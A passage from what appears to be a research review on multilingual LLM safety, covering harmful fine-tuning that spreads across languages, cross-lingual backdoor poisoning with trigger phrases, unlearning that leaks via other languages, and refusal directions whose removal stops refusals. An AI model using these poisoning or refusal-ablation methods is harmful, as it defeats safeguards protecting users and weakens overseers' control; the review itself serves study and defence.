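If a known set of weights carries so much of the damage, an obvious defence is to freeze them, so that later training can't change them. Wei and colleagues had already tried this with safety-related weights in 2024 and found that the attack still worked. They guessed that fine-tuning had found alternative pathways, meaning other weights that could produce the same behaviour. Poppi and colleagues set out to find those pathways. They froze the weights common to the five masks, repeated the attack, ran SIL again on the newly attacked model and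 transplanted the new common set into the original. The violation rates for Qwen-2 were, in per cent:

| Weights transplanted | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the original attack | 31.7 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 29.8 | 23.8 |
| From the attack after freezing | 30.5 | 23.2 | 16.2 | 30.8 | 17.5 |

Fine-tuning had changed an entirely different set of weights and done nearly the same damage, with somewhat less in Chinese and Arabic. Fine-tuning lowers the loss by changing whichever weights are not frozen, and about nine tenths of them could still change. Whether a model refuses depends on a computation that passes through every layer, so training can change the outcome in many places. Preventing this would require freezing so many weights that useful fine-tuning would also become difficult.

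The evidence for alternative pathways comes from the violation rates. Poppi and colleagues also point out that the old and new sets of weights don't overlap, but the method guarantees this because a frozen weight doesn't change, so its score is zero and SIL won't select it.

After freezing, the five masks overlapped by 99.9%. The paper's interpretation is that few weights related to safety remained, so every language had to rely on the same ones. But if so, the second attack should have been harder than it was. The near-perfect overlap could also arise if the movement term common to all the masks almost entirely determined which weights were selected. Either way, the experiment weakens the idea that refusals are located in one particular place, because a set of weights can be sufficient to cause damage in five languages without being necessary for it.

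The last test used Defne, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that open-source developers had fine-tuned on Turkish instructions. It still refused most harmful requests, with a violation rate of 2.9% in Turkish. Poppi and colleagues then copied the common weights they had located in their own attacked Llama-3.1 into Defne. The rate rose to 19.4% in Turkish, 25.7% in English and between 11.7% and 22.6% in Italian, Chinese, Bengali and Arabic. Turkish had played no part in choosing the weights, so this is the paper's clearest sign that the damage is not limited to the languages used to find those weights. The owner of a derived model also can't assume that further training has protected it from an attack developed on the original model.

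Poppi and colleagues conclude that companies that fine-tune models for customers should screen training data for harmful examples in every language. A filter that checks only English text would miss 100 harmful examples in Tagalog, and those could weaken the model's refusals in English.

### Backdoors planted in one or two languages

The attacks described so far change a model's behaviour whatever the user writes. A backdoor changes it only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding poisoned training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour, so the model learns to connect them. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. If backdoors cross languages, an attacker could plant one in a language whose data few people check and use it in others.

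He, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on instruction tuning in *TUBA*. They assumed an attacker who can add poisoned examples in one or two languages to a public dataset but can't control the training. The dataset covered twelve languages, six European and six Asian, with 5,000 training examples each. The trigger was an innocuous sentence at the end of the user's instruction. It was meant to make a poisoned model give a fixed hateful reply, refuse a reasonable request, or name a defunct company. The refusal backdoor makes a model refuse too much, which is the reverse of the harm in the rest of this section. At test time, He and colleagues translated the trigger into each language, so the model had to react to a sentence it had never seen in training.

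Most of the experiments used BLOOM-7.1B, an open multilingual model. For every language tested, poisoning a fifth of its examples (1.7% of all the training data) made the hateful reply appear in over 99% of triggered tests in that language. Transfer to other languages was uneven, and most of the strong transfer occurred when the poisoned language was Russian, Japanese, Vietnamese or Chinese. Poisoning Chinese, for instance, brought the rate above 50% in English and Vietnamese.

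Poisoning two languages from different families worked much better. With Portuguese and Vietnamese poisoned, the rate averaged 71.3% over all twelve languages and exceeded 98% in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. With Spanish and Indonesian poisoned, it averaged 61.6%, or 53.9% excluding the two poisoned languages. With this pair, the hateful reply appeared in 98.7% of French tests and 92.3% of Chinese tests, but in none of the German tests and at most 8% of those in Japanese, Korean and Thai.

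He and colleagues explain the split by BLOOM's pretraining, which did not include German, Russian, Japanese, Korean or Thai. This fits most of the results, though Russian fits less well, with a rate of 46.8%. The backdoor reached Chinese but not German, even though German is much more closely related to Spanish, so its spread depended on how well the model knew the language. In the model's activations, triggered inputs in languages that the backdoor reached were also closer to the poisoned ones than triggered inputs in languages it missed. Larger versions of BLOOM were more susceptible. For refusals in the language of the question, the average rate in the largest model was almost twice that in the smallest, which has 560 million weights.

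The most striking figures came from OpenAI's models. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on either French or Chinese data, with a fifth of the examples poisoned so that a trigger produced refusals. With the trigger translated into each of the twelve languages, GPT-4o refused in 99.5% of tests after the French poisoning and 99.7% after the Chinese. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 88.7% after the Chinese poisoning, with a low rate in Thai. The paper's headline result, a 99% average across 26 languages, comes from an easier test in which the instruction and trigger stayed in the language of the poisoned data and only the language of the reply changed. Even in Yoruba the rates were 95.7% and 88.7%.

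The triggers can also be topics or names rather than fixed sentences. He and colleagues made the models refuse any request about sport, or any that mentioned Barack Obama, and both triggers worked across languages at near-perfect rates in the OpenAI models. A filter that looks for odd phrases would miss these triggers because they appear in ordinary requests, such as a question about football.

They tried four defences on BLOOM with the Spanish and Indonesian poisoning. Deleting suspicious words from the input reduced the average rate of hateful replies from 61.6% to 51.9%. Fine-tuning on clean examples in all twelve languages reduced it only to 53.9%, and a method that searches for and removes backdoors inside the model reduced it to 54.7%. The fourth defence, which compares the suspect model's output with a trusted model's as it generates text, eliminated the hateful replies. But it requires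 a clean reference model, because He and colleagues showed that a poisoned reference passes on its own backdoor, and anyone with a clean model of the same quality would have little need of the suspect one. Later attacks use the language of the input itself as the trigger, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists defence against such triggers as an open problem.

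### A backdoor that mostly stayed put

Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) got much more mixed results in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*. They trained three models to rate the toxicity of sentences in English, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. They inserted a rare, meaningless token into harmless sentences in one language at a time and labelled those sentences toxic. They then measured how often the token made the model call a harmless sentence toxic in each of the six languages. They used 600, 800 or 1,000 poisoned sentences, which made up 2.5%, 3.3% or 4.2% of the training data.

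For the middle amount, the paper gives average success rates of 71.6% for Google's Gemma-7B, 18.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 13.5% for Aya-Expanse-8B, and calls these cross-lingual transfer. The averages include tests in the poisoned language, however, where no transfer has to take place. Separating the two in the paper's detailed tables gives the following averages, in per cent:

| Model | Tested in | 2.5% poisoned | 3.3% poisoned | 4.2% poisoned |
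|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | the poisoned language | 96.0 | 97.5 | 89.2 |
| Gemma | the other five | 57.8 | 66.4 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.1 | the poisoned language | 22.8 | 55.6 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | the other five | 4.0 | 10.9 | 8.6 |
| Aya-Expanse | the poisoned language | 73.4 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| Aya-Expanse | the other five | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Llama's low transfer at 2.5% is weak evidence, because the backdoor hardly worked even in the poisoned language. The result at 4.2% is more informative, because the token worked 88% of the time in the poisoned language but only 8.6% of the time elsewhere. Aya-Expanse is harder to reconcile with the idea that better multilingual models spread backdoors more readily. Its developers designed it to serve many languages, but the backdoor barely spread beyond the poisoned one.

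When 3.3% of Gemma's training data was poisoned in English, the token worked in 82.8% to 99.8% of tests in every other language, but with 4.2% poisoned, it worked in at most 2.4%. The 200 extra poisoned sentences seem unlikely to have confined the backdoor to English, especially as He and colleagues found that more poison generally meant more transfer, up to a plateau. Beniwal and colleagues tried a range of training settings, so the runs may differ in more than the amount of poison. The models' ordinary accuracy also suggests this. Gemma classified 64.8% of English sentences correctly after training on clean data but 86.5% after training on data with 3.3% poisoned in English, and poison shouldn't improve accuracy that much. Until someone repeats the runs, the sudden drop at 4.2% is better treated as a sign of instability than as a general rule about how much poison makes a backdoor spread.

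### Why the two backdoor studies disagree

Much of the contrast between the two papers comes from their choice of models. He and colleagues led with BLOOM and GPT-4o, and the other paper with Gemma, Llama-3.1 and Aya. When He and colleagues also tried three models trained mainly on English, they too found Gemma highly susceptible and Llama much less so. With Spanish and Indonesian poisoned, Gemma averaged 95% over twelve languages in three of the scenarios, while Llama 3 averaged below 12% for the hateful reply and for refusals in English. Llama 3's rates were low partly because it tended to give the hateful reply or the refusal in the language of the question, and the scoring counted only English ones. Its rates rose considerably once He and colleagues counted those replies, but overall they were still lower than the other models'.

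The designs also differed in ways that could matter:

| | He and colleagues | Beniwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour planted | A hateful reply, a refusal or a company name | A wrong toxicity label |
| Trigger | A whole sentence, translated for each test language | One rare token, the same in every language |
| Languages poisoned at once | One or two of twelve | One of six |
| Share of training data poisoned | 1.7% per language in the main tests | 2.5% to 4.2% |

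A backdoor should transfer between languages more easily if its trigger stays the same, because the model doesn't have to recognise a translation. He and colleagues tested this on BLOOM by keeping the trigger in English for every test language. The average rates rose above 95%, about 35 points higher than with translated triggers. So the fixed trigger Beniwal and colleagues used can't be what limited the backdoor's transfer in Llama-3.1, and if anything it should have made transfer easier.

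A model with shared middle layers can represent the French and Chinese versions of a sentence in much the same way because they have the same meaning, but a rare token is only a string of characters without meaning. Beniwal and colleagues also tried the token in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. With 3.3% of the data poisoned in English, Gemma's rate on Hindi sentences was 92.6% with the original token and 0.4% with the Devanagari version. They describe the two versions as comparable, but the rates in their tables differ widely for transfer into Hindi. The models had apparently learned to react to the characters.

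The number of poisoned languages probably matters too. A model that sees the trigger only in Spanish can learn either "this trigger" or "this trigger in Spanish", since both rules fit the data equally well. If it sees the trigger in Spanish and Indonesian, the general rule becomes the simpler one. This would explain why poisoning a second language helped the attack spread so much in BLOOM. It doesn't explain why one language was enough in GPT-4o, but that model's fine-tuning data contained no other language. BLOOM's data included thousands of normal examples in each unpoisoned language, which may have helped keep its behaviour in those languages unchanged. The training method may also matter. Beniwal and colleagues used LoRA, while He and colleagues trained BLOOM with the set-up from Stanford's Alpaca project, which updates all the weights. Neither team tested the effect of changing only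 the method.

The same reasoning may explain why harmful fine-tuning spread across languages much more consistently than the rare token did. To plant a backdoor, training has to teach the model a new association from poisoned examples mixed with normal ones. The 100 harmful examples that Poppi and colleagues used contained no refusals in any language, so nothing in the data trained the model to comply in English while still refusing in Bengali. Qi and colleagues had reduced the damage by adding English refusals to English harmful data. Adding Bengali refusals instead would test whether a model can stop refusing in one language but continue in another.

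## Information unlearned in one language is found again in another (2024)

Harmful fine-tuning usually weakens refusals well beyond the language of its training data. In 2024 three teams tested whether unlearning spreads as widely, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, unlearning the Harry Potter books in English also appeared to reduce a model's familiarity with them in Spanish and Russian. In another, unlearning in English had almost no effect on other languages. In the third, the outcome depended on the language in which the model had learned the information. None of the teams tested hazardous knowledge of the kind in WMDP, and all of their models are several generations old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

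### Harry Potter in Spanish and Russian

In 2023 Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget the world of Harry Potter. Their training text replaced names and terms peculiar to the books with generic ones. They measured the result with a score called Familiarity. The model continues a passage related to the books, and GPT-4 grades the continuation from 0 to 3. A 3 means that the continuation contains a name or detail unique to the books that was not in the prompt. A 2 means that it has only typical themes, such as wizards. If $n_3$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of continuations with those grades, out of $N$ in all, then

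$$\text{Familiarity} = \frac{n_3 + 0.2\,n_2}{N}$$

The unlearned model scored 0.09, which was 77% lower than the original.

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) put this model through eight tests. One was to query it in other languages, which none of the 17 earlier unlearning works in the paper's survey had done. GPT-4 translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. Familiarity with Harry Potter fell sharply in these languages even for the original Llama 2, which left little for unlearning to remove. It fell sharply for the unlearned model too, which still scored lower than the original. Lynch and colleagues took this as a sign that the unlearning had carried over, but cautioned that Llama 2 was too weak in both languages for a good test.

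Other attempts to recover the knowledge did better. Jailbreak prompts raised the unlearned model's Familiarity score modestly, and adding the first lines of the first book or a summary of the series to the prompt also raised it. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the books, brought the score close to that of the original Llama 2. On trivia questions about the books, the unlearned model did about as well as the original even without these attempts, and it did better on questions that called for a short written answer. Simple classifiers could also identify the right answers to easy questions from its activations as accurately as from the original's.

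The trivia result makes the Spanish and Russian result harder to interpret. Lynch and colleagues suspected that Familiarity overstates how well this method works, because a high score requires words that the training taught the model to avoid, whereas a model can answer a trivia question with "A" or "B". They translated only the Familiarity prompts. The model may therefore have learned a habit of avoiding certain words, which carried over to Spanish and Russian, while keeping the knowledge even in English. Trivia questions in Spanish would have been a better test, provided that Llama 2 could answer them before the unlearning.

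### Sentences and facts in ten languages

Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, used two sizes each of XGLM and BLOOM, multilingual models with between 560 million and 3 billion weights. They took the same sentences in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Basque, Urdu, Telugu and Swahili, from the translation benchmark FLORES-200. They also took fill-in-the-blank facts in nine languages, such as the country whose capital is Paris, from BMLAMA-53. The models had to forget 32 items from each dataset.

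For the sentences, Choi and colleagues measured memorization accuracy, the percentage of tokens that the model predicts correctly on its first guess, given the preceding tokens. When they ran unlearning on BLOOM with only English sentences, accuracy did not drop significantly in the other languages. They concluded that existing methods do not carry over between languages, which would let anyone retrieve private or copyrighted text by asking in another language.

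Their own method, LINGTEA, unlearns in all the languages during a single run. Training picks a language at random for each sentence in the forget set and applies gradient ascent to the sentence in that language. It then does ordinary training on the retain set, again with randomly chosen languages, and keeps alternating between the two. The new part is the retain term. A common way to preserve a model's abilities is to keep its predictions close to those of a frozen copy of the original, called the teacher. In a language that the teacher hardly knows, this only preserves poor predictions. LINGTEA therefore mixes two losses:

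$$L_{\text{retain}} = \kappa\, L_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{text}}$$

Here $L_{\text{teacher}}$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the teacher's, and $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the sentence. The weight $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, is the teacher's average confidence in the tokens of the sentence. If $\kappa$ is 0.8 for a French sentence and 0.1 for its Telugu translation, the model mostly imitates the teacher on the French sentence and mostly learns directly from the text of the Telugu one.

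For the 3-billion-weight BLOOM, memorization accuracy before and after LINGTEA was, in per cent:

| Sentences | English | Five high-resource languages | Four low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| To forget, before | 35.8 | 35.1 | 27.2 |
| To forget, after | 17.8 | 21.0 | 17.0 |
| Others, before | 36.6 | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Others, after | 35.5 | 34.9 | 24.9 |

The method lowered accuracy on the chosen sentences in all ten languages and did little harm elsewhere. But before unlearning, BLOOM predicted the sentences it was supposed to forget no better than other sentences, and in English the same was true of all four models. This is a problem for the experiment, because nothing suggests that the models had memorised these sentences. A retain-only oracle would presumably have scored about 36 in English, the same as BLOOM before unlearning. So the fact that English unlearning left the French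 scores unchanged does not show that any memorised French text remained exposed.

The successful unlearning looks odd for the same reason. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, rose from 42 to about 21 million on the English sentences to forget, but only from 43 to 51 on the others. A model that had never seen the sentences would give them an ordinary perplexity. Bronec and Helcl (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, warn that anyone with a model's weights can infer which outputs unlearning has suppressed, and an anomaly this large would make that easier.

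The facts are a better test, because models learn such facts in pretraining. The larger BLOOM filled 50.0% of the English blanks correctly before LINGTEA and 19.8% afterwards. In the five other high-resource languages, the average fell from 24.4% to 6.3%, with no loss on facts outside the forget set. In the smaller XGLM, the English score fell only from 28.1% to 25.0%, compared with a fall to 5.2% when Choi and colleagues applied the method to one language at a time. They call this slower version their oracle, but it is not a retain-only oracle. They describe the English-only experiment in terms of memorization accuracy, so it does not show whether a model that forgets a fact in English still has it in Spanish.

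### False news with a known source

In *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, Lu and Koehn (2024) controlled the language in which a model learned the information, which neither of these experiments did. They invented the information themselves by adding a false detail to each of 100 news items. One such detail was that some works in a New York exhibition of AI art contained hidden messages. They used GPT-4o to expand the items into 10,000 true articles and 2,000 false ones, then machine-translated the false ones into German, French, Chinese, Russian, Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian.

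Lu and Koehn then fine-tuned nine copies of Llama-3-8B, each on the true articles in English and the false articles in a different one of the nine languages. This design imitates a developer whose filters catch false text in English but miss it in other languages. A tenth copy, trained only on true articles, approximated a retain-only oracle.

The researchers asked each model 100 questions in all nine languages about the false details, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer contained the false detail. Human annotators checked a sample, and their judgements did not differ significantly from GPT-4's. The tenth copy gave almost no false answers, so the false answers from the other nine came from the false articles.

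The false details crossed languages unevenly. When the question was in the language of the false articles, each model repeated at least 60 of the 100 details. Between two high-resource languages the count often exceeded 40. Details from the Hausa articles appeared in 82 answers to Hausa questions but in no more than 11 in any other language. (The paper also puts the count for English questions at 20 or more whatever the learning language, which can't be right if the Hausa figure is.)

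For the unlearning, Lu and Koehn ran gradient ascent on newly written versions of the false articles, with ordinary training on true ones. They stopped early if the quality of answers about the true news fell by more than 20%. When the false articles had been in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers, whatever the query language. When the learning language was not English, the changes in the number of false answers were:

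| Unlearning language | English questions | Questions in the learning language | Other high-resource languages | Other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | Smaller falls, some rises |
| The learning language | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| Half English, half the learning language | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed |

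Suppose a developer trains a model in English to unlearn a falsehood it learned in German, then tests it in English. On these averages, 90% of the false answers in English would be gone, and the developer could easily miss that almost half remained in German. More training would not have helped, because the reduction in German reached 55% early and then stalled.

Unlearning in German instead would have seemed even more successful when tested in German, but it would have left the English answers in place. The 11% rise in English is less certain than the rest of the table because it has no margin of error. It is also a relative change, so if the model had started with 40 false answers, it would have given only four or five more.

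### Why the learning language might matter

To explain the pattern, Lu and Koehn checked which languages the models had answered in before unlearning. When a question about a false detail was in a high-resource language, the models used English in 62% of their answers, the language of the question in 46% and the learning language in 30%. These figures overlap because one answer can mix several languages. When the question was in a low-resource language, the models often used the learning language.

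Lu and Koehn infer that the model answers French questions, for example, using knowledge that has already transferred between languages, while it answers Urdu questions using weights still tied to the original false articles. Unlearning in English would then work for the French questions, and unlearning in the language of those articles for the Urdu ones.

This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The paper does not report whether the false answers that disappeared were in the language of the unlearning data. If they were, the training may only have stopped the models from stating the detail in that language.

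Damage to the models could also account for part of the result. Lu and Koehn repeated the procedure on the chat version of Llama 3 and gave it translated tests of school mathematics and science. Its accuracy was, in per cent:

| Test language | Before | After English unlearning | After unlearning in the learning language | After both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92 | 85 | 67 | 92 |
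| Chinese | 77 | 67 | 30 | 75 |
| Urdu | 64 | 43 | 26 | 63 |
| Hausa | 30 | 27 | 7 | 30 |

Unlearning in the learning language did severe damage, especially in languages the model already handled poorly. False answers in low-resource languages may therefore have fallen by 84% partly because the models could no longer answer much in those languages. The damage can't be the whole explanation, since false answers in English rose slightly even though English accuracy fell by 25 points.

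The half-and-half mixture removed more false answers and did almost no damage. Lu and Koehn suggest that combining languages makes the training target the meaning of the false articles rather than general properties of a language. This explanation fits the account of shared middle layers, but they did not examine the models' activations to test it.

To use the mixture, a developer has to know the learning language. Lu and Koehn propose identifying it by perplexity. In the model trained on false articles in Armenian, such text had a perplexity of 1.09 in Armenian, compared with 3.43 in the original chat model. The differences in other languages were proportionally much smaller. This method helps only a developer who already has the text the model should forget, and it would be less useful for information learned in several languages. Lu and Koehn acknowledge that real false news often circulates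 in several languages at once, which their design excluded. Lu and Koehn (2025) published the work as *Learn and Unlearn* at EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference, in November 2025.

### Unlearning in twenty other languages

Lu and Koehn also tried unlearning with the forget set translated into 20 other languages, from Spanish and Japanese to Kabyle and Lingala, none of which were among the original nine. False answers fell in the three new languages they checked. In the original nine, however, false answers rose by 30% for English questions, 25% for other high-resource languages and 117% for low-resource ones.

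Lu and Koehn conclude that unlearning removes information from one language through shortcuts that push it behind language barriers into others, but the experiment does not show information moving between languages. The 20 languages did not include English or the learning language, which had worked so well together. The forget set was also only twice as large as before, so each language had about a tenth as many examples as in single-language unlearning.

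These points explain why the false answers didn't disappear, but not why they became more common. Perhaps gradient ascent made the models less likely to answer in the 20 languages and more likely to answer in English or the learning language, where the false details were still available. Lu and Koehn report which languages the models answered in before unlearning but not after, so this is a guess.

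The experiment is therefore poor evidence that unlearning in many languages generally backfires. Choi and colleagues trained on every language they tested, and memorization accuracy on the forget set fell in all ten. Lu and Koehn did show that unlearning in some languages can't be relied on to protect the rest, even related ones. Unlearning in Dutch removed 27 false answers to German questions, but unlearning in Hindi removed only three false answers to Urdu questions.

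### Why the three results seem to disagree

Once one compares what each team set out to remove and how it looked for what was left, most of the conflict goes away:

| | Lynch and colleagues | Choi and colleagues | Lu and Koehn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning language | Probably mostly English | Unknown | One, chosen by the researchers |
| Languages that held the information | Unknown | Possibly several for the facts, perhaps none for the sentences | One directly, others through transfer |
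| What counted as a leak | Names and themes from the books | The exact next token | The false detail, in any wording |
| Effect of English unlearning on other languages | Lower Familiarity | Almost none | Strong if the learning language was English, partial otherwise |

Llama 2 had probably learned about Harry Potter mainly from English text, as in the case where Lu and Koehn found that English unlearning worked in every language. If a model can answer in Russian only by using what it learned in English, unlearning in English may remove the Russian answer too. The Russian answer may survive if the model also learned the fact from Russian text, as in the opening example from Xiang and colleagues.

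Information that appears in many languages in a model's training data is probably harder to remove. Choi and colleagues give the example of *The Little Prince*, which a model may have memorised in several translations. The falsehoods Lu and Koehn tried to remove were easier targets because each had a single source, and unlearning with a mixture of that source's language and English was enough. Neither team tested whether two languages would be enough for a book with dozens of translations.

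Differences in scoring also widen the gap between the results. Gradient ascent on an English sentence makes its particular token sequence less likely. The French translation uses mostly different tokens, so the objective doesn't directly lower their probability, and memorization accuracy counts only exact matches with those tokens. Lu and Koehn's judge looked for the false detail in any wording or language, so it could detect a loss of meaning that exact token matching might miss. Familiarity depends heavily on characteristic names, and a model can retain a book's plot without producing those names.

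Bronec and Helcl make a similar complaint about the whole field, saying that studies of cross-lingual unlearning are hard to compare because they use different datasets and metrics. Later, more systematic measurements have still found limited transfer between languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports that transfer depends on how closely two languages are related and on their resources. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that fewer than 20% of the alternative language routes to a fact closed as fully as the route used for unlearning.

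## How far languages share one refusal mechanism (2025 to 2026)

Harmful fine-tuning in one language weakens refusals in many others, while safety training in English carries over poorly. A single refusal mechanism shared by every language would easily explain the first finding but make the second puzzling. Since 2025, researchers have looked for such a mechanism in open models, first as a direction in the activations and then as a small set of neurons. They have found considerable overlap between languages, but the clearest evidence comes from languages in which the models already refuse fairly reliably.

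### Computing a refusal direction

A refusal direction is the difference between two averages, as in Oppong and colleagues' calculation. If $h_l(x)$ is a model's activation at layer $l$ after it has read prompt $x$, then

$$r_l = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h_l(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h_l(x)$$

where the two $D$s are sets of harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose that activations consisted of only two numbers, averaging (3, 7) on harmful prompts and (3, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (0, 5). Whatever the two sets have in common, such as ordinary grammar, cancels out, and what distinguishes them remains.

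Researchers then test whether the direction affects behaviour by removing or adding it. To remove it, they delete the part of each activation that lies along it, so that (3, 7) becomes (3, 0). Adding it makes a prompt's activations more like those of a harmful prompt. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing a single direction stops most refusals in English.

The name is slightly imprecise because the calculation does not isolate refusal. A model refuses most of the harmful prompts in the first set, so the difference combines its recognition that a prompt is harmful with its preparation to refuse.

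### Directions taken from four languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a refusal direction computed in one language works in others. They machine-translated English prompts into 13 languages and tested models on 572 harmful prompts in each of the 14 languages, including English. An automatic classifier judged the answers after translation back into English.

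Before any intervention, the models' compliance with harmful prompts varied widely by language. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Google's Gemma-2-9B complied with 56.6% in Yoruba and less than 8% in every other language.

Removing the English refusal direction substantially raised compliance with harmful prompts in all 14 languages. Wang and colleagues then computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and tested them on three models. Removing any one of these directions raised compliance to around 90% or more in the languages where the models had previously refused. Even in Yoruba, Gemma's compliance rose to over 90%. Adding a direction lowered compliance. With the English direction added, Gemma complied with no harmful prompts in most languages, but still complied with 28% in Yoruba.

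Wang and colleagues checked the model's general ability, because an intervention that broke the model might also stop refusals. Removing the English refusal direction from Llama-3.1 cut its refusal rate from 99% to 2%, but its score on a test of academic subjects fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. The refusal directions from different languages were also roughly parallel.

Removing the Thai direction stops refusals in English, even though that direction comes entirely from Thai prompts. This is strong evidence for a largely shared mechanism.

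A shared refusal direction would also explain why harmful fine-tuning spreads between languages, since training that weakens the direction's influence on English answers would weaken it in every language that relies on it. This explanation also fits why Poppi and colleagues failed to protect a model by freezing weights, because many weights in many layers can affect one direction.

Wang and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, so the link to harmful fine-tuning is an inference. One could test it by measuring, before and after a fine-tuning attack in English, how strongly harmful prompts in several languages activate the refusal direction and how much that direction affects refusals.

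### How a shared mechanism can produce weak refusals

A model can refuse at different rates in languages that share a refusal mechanism, because prompts in some languages may activate it too weakly. Suppose a model refuses whenever the activation along the shared direction exceeds 5, and harmful prompts average 10 in English but 4 in Yoruba. The model would refuse most of the English prompts and answer most of the Yoruba ones.

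If harmful fine-tuning in English raises the threshold to 12, refusals largely disappear in both languages. Safety training in English can't help Yoruba as easily. The model already refuses harmful English prompts, so more English examples would do little to strengthen the Yoruba signal. Lowering the threshold would produce more refusals in Yoruba, but if harmless Yoruba prompts reach 3, the model would also refuse many of those. This would explain why training that removes refusals transfers across languages more easily than training that adds them.

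The best evidence for this account in Wang and colleagues' work comes from harmful prompts that the models had answered. The activations for these prompts lay between those for harmless prompts and those for harmful prompts that the models refused. Shifting them towards the refused group reduced compliance from 100% to between 0% and 25% across three models and six languages. The models could therefore refuse in these languages, but the prompts had not triggered a refusal. Yoruba, the language with the weakest refusals, was not one of the six.

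Wang and colleagues also measured how cleanly harmful and harmless prompts separated, using a silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. The separation was cleanest in English for all three models, as the account predicts. But Llama scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), even though it complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba prompts formed compact clusters, which raised the score even though the clusters were close together. That may be right, but then the score can't explain why Llama's refusals were weak in Yoruba.

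Evidence from more languages also points to a weak signal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* scores prompts in 23 languages along a harmfulness direction taken from high-resource languages. In most of the 23, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but scores were smaller overall in low-resource languages. Oppong and colleagues' near-zero and negative scores in African languages, however, suggest that the problem is more than a weak version of the English signal.

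### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14, so its poor results could have been peculiar to it. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik, using one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Compliance with harmful prompts was, in per cent:

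| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Compliance in Bashkir and Tajik was already so high that it could not rise much further. Ivanova therefore divided each change by the largest rise that was possible:

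$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

where $c$ is the compliance rate as a fraction. Removing the English direction raised Tajik compliance by only 7.1 points, but only 8.0 were available, so $\Delta$ is 0.89. In other words, the few refusals that the model did give in Tajik mostly depended on the English direction. In Bashkir the figure is 0.81.

The Bashkir and Tajik directions had much less effect. Removing the Bashkir direction barely reduced English refusals and made the model refuse more often in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. Directions transfer well from languages in which the model refuses reliably or fairly reliably, while those from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusals in any language.

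The last claim is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian ($\Delta$ = 0.63) and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. Both changes are much larger than the margins of error.

The asymmetry may also be partly due to the method. Researchers choose the direction whose removal most reduces refusals, but the model refuses only about a tenth of harmful prompts in Bashkir, so there are few refusals to reduce. The Bashkir direction may therefore be a poor estimate of a mechanism that Bashkir shares with English. Removing the English direction also reduces refusals in Bashkir, which supports this explanation, because a separate Bashkir mechanism should have remained intact.

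Other results are harder to reconcile with a fully shared mechanism. Adding the English direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. If a weak signal were the only problem, adding enough of the direction should have restored nearly all refusals, so either too little was added or something later in the computation was also missing. The Bashkir direction was also almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer where Ivanova compared them, and the two were more alike only in later layers.

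The silhouette scores fit the weak-signal account better than they did in the earlier experiment. English scored 0.36 and Belarusian 0.17, while Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir all scored below 0.09. But Ivanova counted every answer that was not a refusal as compliance, so some of the Bashkir answers she counted may be irrelevant text from a model that did not understand the prompt. She checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native proficiency in any of the three languages.

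### Neurons that several languages share

A direction summarises an activation but doesn't identify which parts of the model produce it. Two teams have looked for those parts among individual neurons, here meaning single rows, columns or output coordinates of a model's weight matrices.

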